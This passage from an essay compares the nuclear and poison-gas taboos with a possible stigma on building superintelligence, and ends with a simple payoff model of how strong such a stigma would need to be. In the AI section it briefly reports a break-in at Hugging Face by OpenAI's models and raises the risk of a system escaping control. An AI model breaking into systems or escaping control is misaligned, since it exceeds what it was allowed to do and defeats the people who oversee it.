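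A taboo on one weapon can also make others seem more acceptable. The United States dropped explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs on Vietnam without breaking the nuclear taboo. Price sees the same drawback in the stigma against gas. In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), he says he doesn't think dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons. He accepts that singling out gas has helped make "conventional" weapons seem normal, but he still thinks the taboo is worth upholding.

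Tannenwald argues that the taboo made nuclear use less likely, and that the pattern of restraint since 1945 can't be explained without it. She doesn't claim that it explains most of that restraint. Her claim is modest but hard to test, because a government that was less likely to use a weapon may look exactly like one that was never going to use it.

### Restraint when nobody could retaliate

For about ten years after 1945, the United States had either the only nuclear weapons or far more of them than the Soviet Union. American leaders thought their conventional forces were weak, and their strategy relied more and more on nuclear weapons. Yet they did not use them in the crises over Berlin, Korea, the islands of Quemoy and Matsu off the Chinese coast, or Dien Bien Phu, where the French were losing their war in Indochina. Tannenwald adds later cases in which a nuclear power did not use them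 against an enemy that had none: the United States in Vietnam and the Gulf, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

Weaker states also behaved as if they expected this restraint. China attacked American forces in Korea before it had nuclear weapons, Argentina attacked the Falklands in 1982, and Iraq attacked Israel and American forces in 1991. Tannenwald suggests these governments may have counted on the widespread revulsion against nuclear weapons to protect them.

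Price and Tannenwald make a similar list for gas, which includes the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Their most striking example is from the Pacific, where American troops fought Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. They argue that gas would have been enormously effective there and that the United States had no retaliation to fear. The second claim may be slightly too strong, since Japan had used gas in China, but Japan could hardly have gassed American cities the way Germany could have gassed London.

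The list also includes Vietnam, although American forces used tear gas there and CSIS counts the war among those in which armies used chemical weapons. Vietnam is an example of restraint only if the taboo covers only lethal gas.

Factors other than the taboo and fear of retaliation may also explain why the United States held back. In some early crises it was short of bombs, or its officials doubted that bombs would work against the available targets, or its allies objected. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge all of this and add that luck played a part. Sceptics also point out that since 1945 the United States has never faced a crisis in which its vital interests were at stake and nuclear weapons might have saved them, so the taboo has never had a hard test.

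Price and Tannenwald reply that American leaders considered using nuclear weapons in several crises where much less than national survival was at stake. Most people now assume that a government could consider this only in the direst circumstances, if at all, so attitudes must have changed. But the Soviet Union also built a large arsenal in the meantime, which gave American leaders a practical reason to be more careful. The decision to rule out nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991 is better evidence for a taboo, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and a small one might have worked on a desert battlefield.

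It may be impossible to separate moral reasons from practical ones completely. Price and Tannenwald think American officials came to see nuclear weapons as having little military use partly because they considered them disproportionate, which is a moral judgement. If so, a weapon's usefulness, which is a condition on all three lists, depends partly on stigma. An analyst explaining restraint could then mistake the effect of stigma for the effect of low usefulness, or the reverse.

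Tannenwald also notes that sceptics of taboos could explain the nuclear taboo by self-interest. Nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and no defence against them is possible, so a convention against using them benefits everyone, whether or not people think the weapons immoral. That explanation is plausible for nuclear weapons but not for gas. Price and Tannenwald note that soldiers can protect themselves against gas better than against any other recent offensive weapon, yet people dread it more than most weapons.

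### How gas became illegitimate

Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asks why gas carries a moral stigma when many other new weapons do not. He and Tannenwald attribute much of the stigma to accident. Delegates at The Hague accepted the ban on gas shells in 1899 largely because they thought it mattered little. After the First World War, the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the armies' chemical warfare departments wanted to survive, so both campaigned for preparedness by exaggerating how terrible the next gas war would be, especially in the United States and Britain. Opponents of gas were making the same predictions, and nobody contradicted either side until it was too late. The campaign for preparedness therefore strengthened the demand for a ban.

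At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, with limits only on its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban anyway. The other delegates accepted it because it seemed to repeat earlier promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical war. The treaty containing the ban never came into effect, but the Geneva Protocol's negotiators used the ban's wording three years later.

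Many people at the time rejected the idea that gas was especially cruel. Germany argued in 1915 that it was no worse than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would force American troops to shoot, shell and bayonet people they could have blinded "for an hour or so" and disarmed.

Governments no longer defend gas in this way, even when they use it. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, it did not claim that gas was humane. Until the last year of its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq denied using gas. It then said it supported the general rule against gas but had a right to defend itself. Price argues in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that Iraq's denials helped reinforce the idea that using gas is aberrant.

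What violators say is therefore evidence of stigma, however many violations there are. A government that denies using a weapon, or pleads exceptional circumstances, shows that it expects others to condemn its use. But a stigma strong enough to make a government lie about gas attacks can still be too weak to prevent them, and it did little for Iraq's victims.

The stigma also protected some people better than others. The 1899 declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, and Price and Tannenwald connect this to the idea that Europeans owed restraint only to "civilised" enemies. Italy said Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the same idea against his critics, telling them, "You are living on a civilized continent."

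Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas, and neither could the Syrians whom Bashar al-Assad's forces gassed, so these cases fit Scharre and Lamberth's explanation as well as Price's. Syria also shows that a stigma can survive a serious violation, because governments kept treating the use of gas as a crime to be punished after they had failed to prevent it. CSIS reports that France responded to the attacks in Syria by launching an international partnership against impunity for chemical weapons use, and that chemical weapons have caused fewer casualties since states adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention.

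### Stigma inside the armed forces

The main enemies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other. The usual explanation, as Price and Tannenwald summarise it, is that each side warned it would retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald themselves argue that the armies were unprepared partly because moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Stigma may therefore have had most of its effect years before the war, when officers were deciding what to buy and how to train.

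The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine warfare and bombing in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). He rated the strength of each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and stood up to challenges, and how widely governments accepted it. The culture of each country's armed services, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight, predicted what the country did in the war better than these ratings did. The rule on submarines was specific, but it did not last once navies saw attacks on merchant ships as the way to use submarines. Britain had built its air force around long-range bombers, while no major army had built its plans around gas.

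Legro's finding weakens the view that stigma works by itself once enough governments have endorsed it. It fits better with Price and Tannenwald's point about preparation, because moral opposition can shape a military service's culture if it comes early enough. A service's culture can also shape moral arguments. American air forces committed to precision bombing before moral arguments between the wars came to center on sparing civilians.

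The US armed forces were fully prepared to use nuclear weapons, unlike gas, so any taboo had to restrain forces that had already bought the weapon and trained with it. Armed forces have no superintelligence to train with, which gives its opponents an opportunity, but they are already learning to depend on the AI systems that lead up to it.

### What surveys find

In a survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Their preferences depended largely on whether nuclear weapons would be more effective. If the nuclear taboo were as strong as the word suggests, most people would refuse to consider using these weapons even when it would help their country.

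*Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2011), an early account of the results, reports that support for a nuclear strike grew as its advantage over a conventional strike in chance of success increased. Most people who still preferred conventional weapons cited worry about setting a dangerous precedent rather than moral objections. That worry is still a reason to keep a rule, but it is closer to the fear of reprisals that Scharre and Lamberth describe than to a taboo.

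Later experiments support the same conclusion. Lawfare describes surveys in the United States and India about hypothetical nuclear strikes, such as in a war with Iran or on a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic laboratory. The researcher randomly varied which country used the weapon. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported the strike even when a foreign country carried it out, and they were no less supportive of a strike by an ally or partner than of one by their own government. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation by the target.

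*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use when more American troops were expected to die without them. Support for using them was especially strong among people with punitive attitudes. The study attributes these results partly to psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

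Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys, including another that Sagan and Valentino published in 2017, use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Respondents are told how likely the strike is to work and what will happen otherwise, which no president can know. *Nuclear Shibboleths* accepts that this research has produced an impressive body of evidence but argues that its theory is flawed. In other surveys, the same publics say they want their governments to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons, though people can want that and still approve of using the weapons in an emergency.

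These experiments measure what the public would accept, but a few officials decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Lawyers, Guns & Money pointed to a wide gap between the two groups in 2011. At the time, almost nobody in Washington, in either party, talked seriously about using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran. Half a century earlier, some policymakers had considered preventive nuclear war a good option. If there is a taboo, it may be stronger among officials than among voters.

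Officials may also be restrained by what they believe about public opinion, even if they are wrong. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, an influential American strategy paper of 1950. NSC 68 predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that many more people abroad, especially in western Europe, would doubt that it was just. The surveys in the United States and India suggest that people may not judge other countries' nuclear strikes so harshly, but a government that fears losing its allies will still be cautious.

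The surveys are therefore strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people find nuclear use unthinkable, but weaker evidence about what a president would do. They also suggest that leaders who broke the taboo to save their own soldiers might face less anger at home than they expect.

### Condemning use and giving up possession

Even if the nuclear taboo is strong, it has not led any of the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm. Preczewski's *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy* finds that norms influence American policy on possessing nuclear weapons as well as on using them, but not necessarily in the same way. A government can say it keeps the bomb so that nobody will ever use one, and many of its citizens will find this respectable.

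However, stigma has reduced the number of states that want nuclear weapons. Tannenwald notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire them as the latest military technology, and that few countries think this way now. She credits much of the change to peace and anti-nuclear movements, which succeeded despite consistent resistance from the US government. States without nuclear weapons had the most to gain from the stigma, since they had no other protection against nuclear attack.

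States condemned the use of gas in 1925 but did not ban its possession until 1993. Even then, some Arab governments opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without defending the use of gas, they objected that the convention would take away their deterrent while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. States that accept a stigma on using a weapon may still refuse to give it up while their rivals keep a worse weapon.

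A ban on superintelligence would have to start with the harder of the two steps, which is to prohibit building it. If the danger is that a system will escape control, that danger begins when someone builds the system, before any army uses it. A stigma on bad uses would therefore not be enough, and neither is the understanding between Trump and Xi about military decisions.

### Alarm about AI

Like the opponents of gas shells in 1899, campaigners against superintelligence have no victims to point to. The nearest thing to a shock so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but it left no injured people to photograph. Price thinks the taboo on gas owes much of its strength to people never getting used to images of gas victims.

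The British and American bills to ban superintelligence, the planned US–China channel for AI incidents and the White House accord all came in the months after the break-in, though some would probably have happened without it. The bills come closest to treating superintelligence as something nobody should build. The channel and the accord treat dangerous AI more like an industrial hazard, which responsible companies and governments should manage while they continue developing AI.

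Building superintelligence carries no stigma yet, judging by how companies and governments talk about it. Iraq hid its use of gas for years, whereas Alibaba openly announced its roadmap to superintelligence and the White House put the term in the name of its dialogue with China. A developer that expected condemnation would choose another word. The campaign's appeals and the parliamentary bills show that many people are alarmed, but those pursuing superintelligence still regard it as a prestigious goal.

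That could change, as it did for earlier weapons. Most Americans supported the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and many thought it morally justified. The firebombing of Tokyo a few months earlier had caused more destruction, and few people saw the new weapon as an irreversible break with earlier warfare. The stigma developed later, after the arrival of far more powerful thermonuclear weapons, and came to cover small nuclear weapons as well as large ones.

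The prestige of civilian AI is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a stigma can attach to one product of an admired industry. Poison gas became illegitimate while chemistry remained respectable. Stigma can also spread to civilian uses. Engineers once proposed peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, and the idea failed even though it had practical applications. Opponents of superintelligence might welcome a stigma that spread to civilian AI, but it would turn people who want AI for medicine or science against them.

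AI companies' warnings may be helping their opponents, as the gas lobby's did in the 1920s. OpenAI publicly rated its own model as a critical cyber risk, and campaigners can quote such warnings against the industry. But the gas lobby's warnings were wildly exaggerated, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's are. Millions of people also use and like AI companies' products, so campaigners have to make people fear a technology they enjoy using every day.

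Campaigners can argue that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including its builders, an argument that opponents of gas never had. But this appeals more to self-interest than to conscience. A general who thinks his engineers can keep control has no reason to heed it, whereas an official could be ashamed to order the use of gas even if he believed it was useful and controllable. A stigma would restrain the general only if he thought it was wrong to risk other people's lives even at odds he considered good.

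### How much stigma would be enough?

The earlier invented example about losing control can also show how strong stigma would have to be. At the lowest risks in that example, a state's expected payoff was 4.5 if it alone built a superintelligence, −14.5 if only the other state did, −8 if both did and 0 if neither did. Suppose that lost allies, sanctions or anger at home reduce the payoff of a state known to have built one by *s*.

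Building alone is then worth 4.5 − *s*, so neither state would want to build first if *s* were more than 4.5. Once a rival has started, building is worth −8 − *s* and holding back is worth −14.5, so a state would still hold back only if *s* were above 6.5. If *s* is between 4.5 and 6.5, each state holds back only as long as it trusts the other to. A moderate stigma can therefore help a ban, but it can't replace inspection or the threat of a response.

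Secrecy makes deterrence harder. If a sole builder had only a one in four chance of being found out, the penalty for discovery would have to exceed 18 to deter it. A state that had gained permanent dominance could ignore sanctions and the loss of allies, so disapproval from abroad would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

People can feel ashamed of their work even if no one else discovers it. A secret military project would need skilled researchers and engineers, and if enough of them thought the work was wrong, some would refuse to join and others might report it. Many people with these skills now work openly for companies that advertise superintelligence as their goal.
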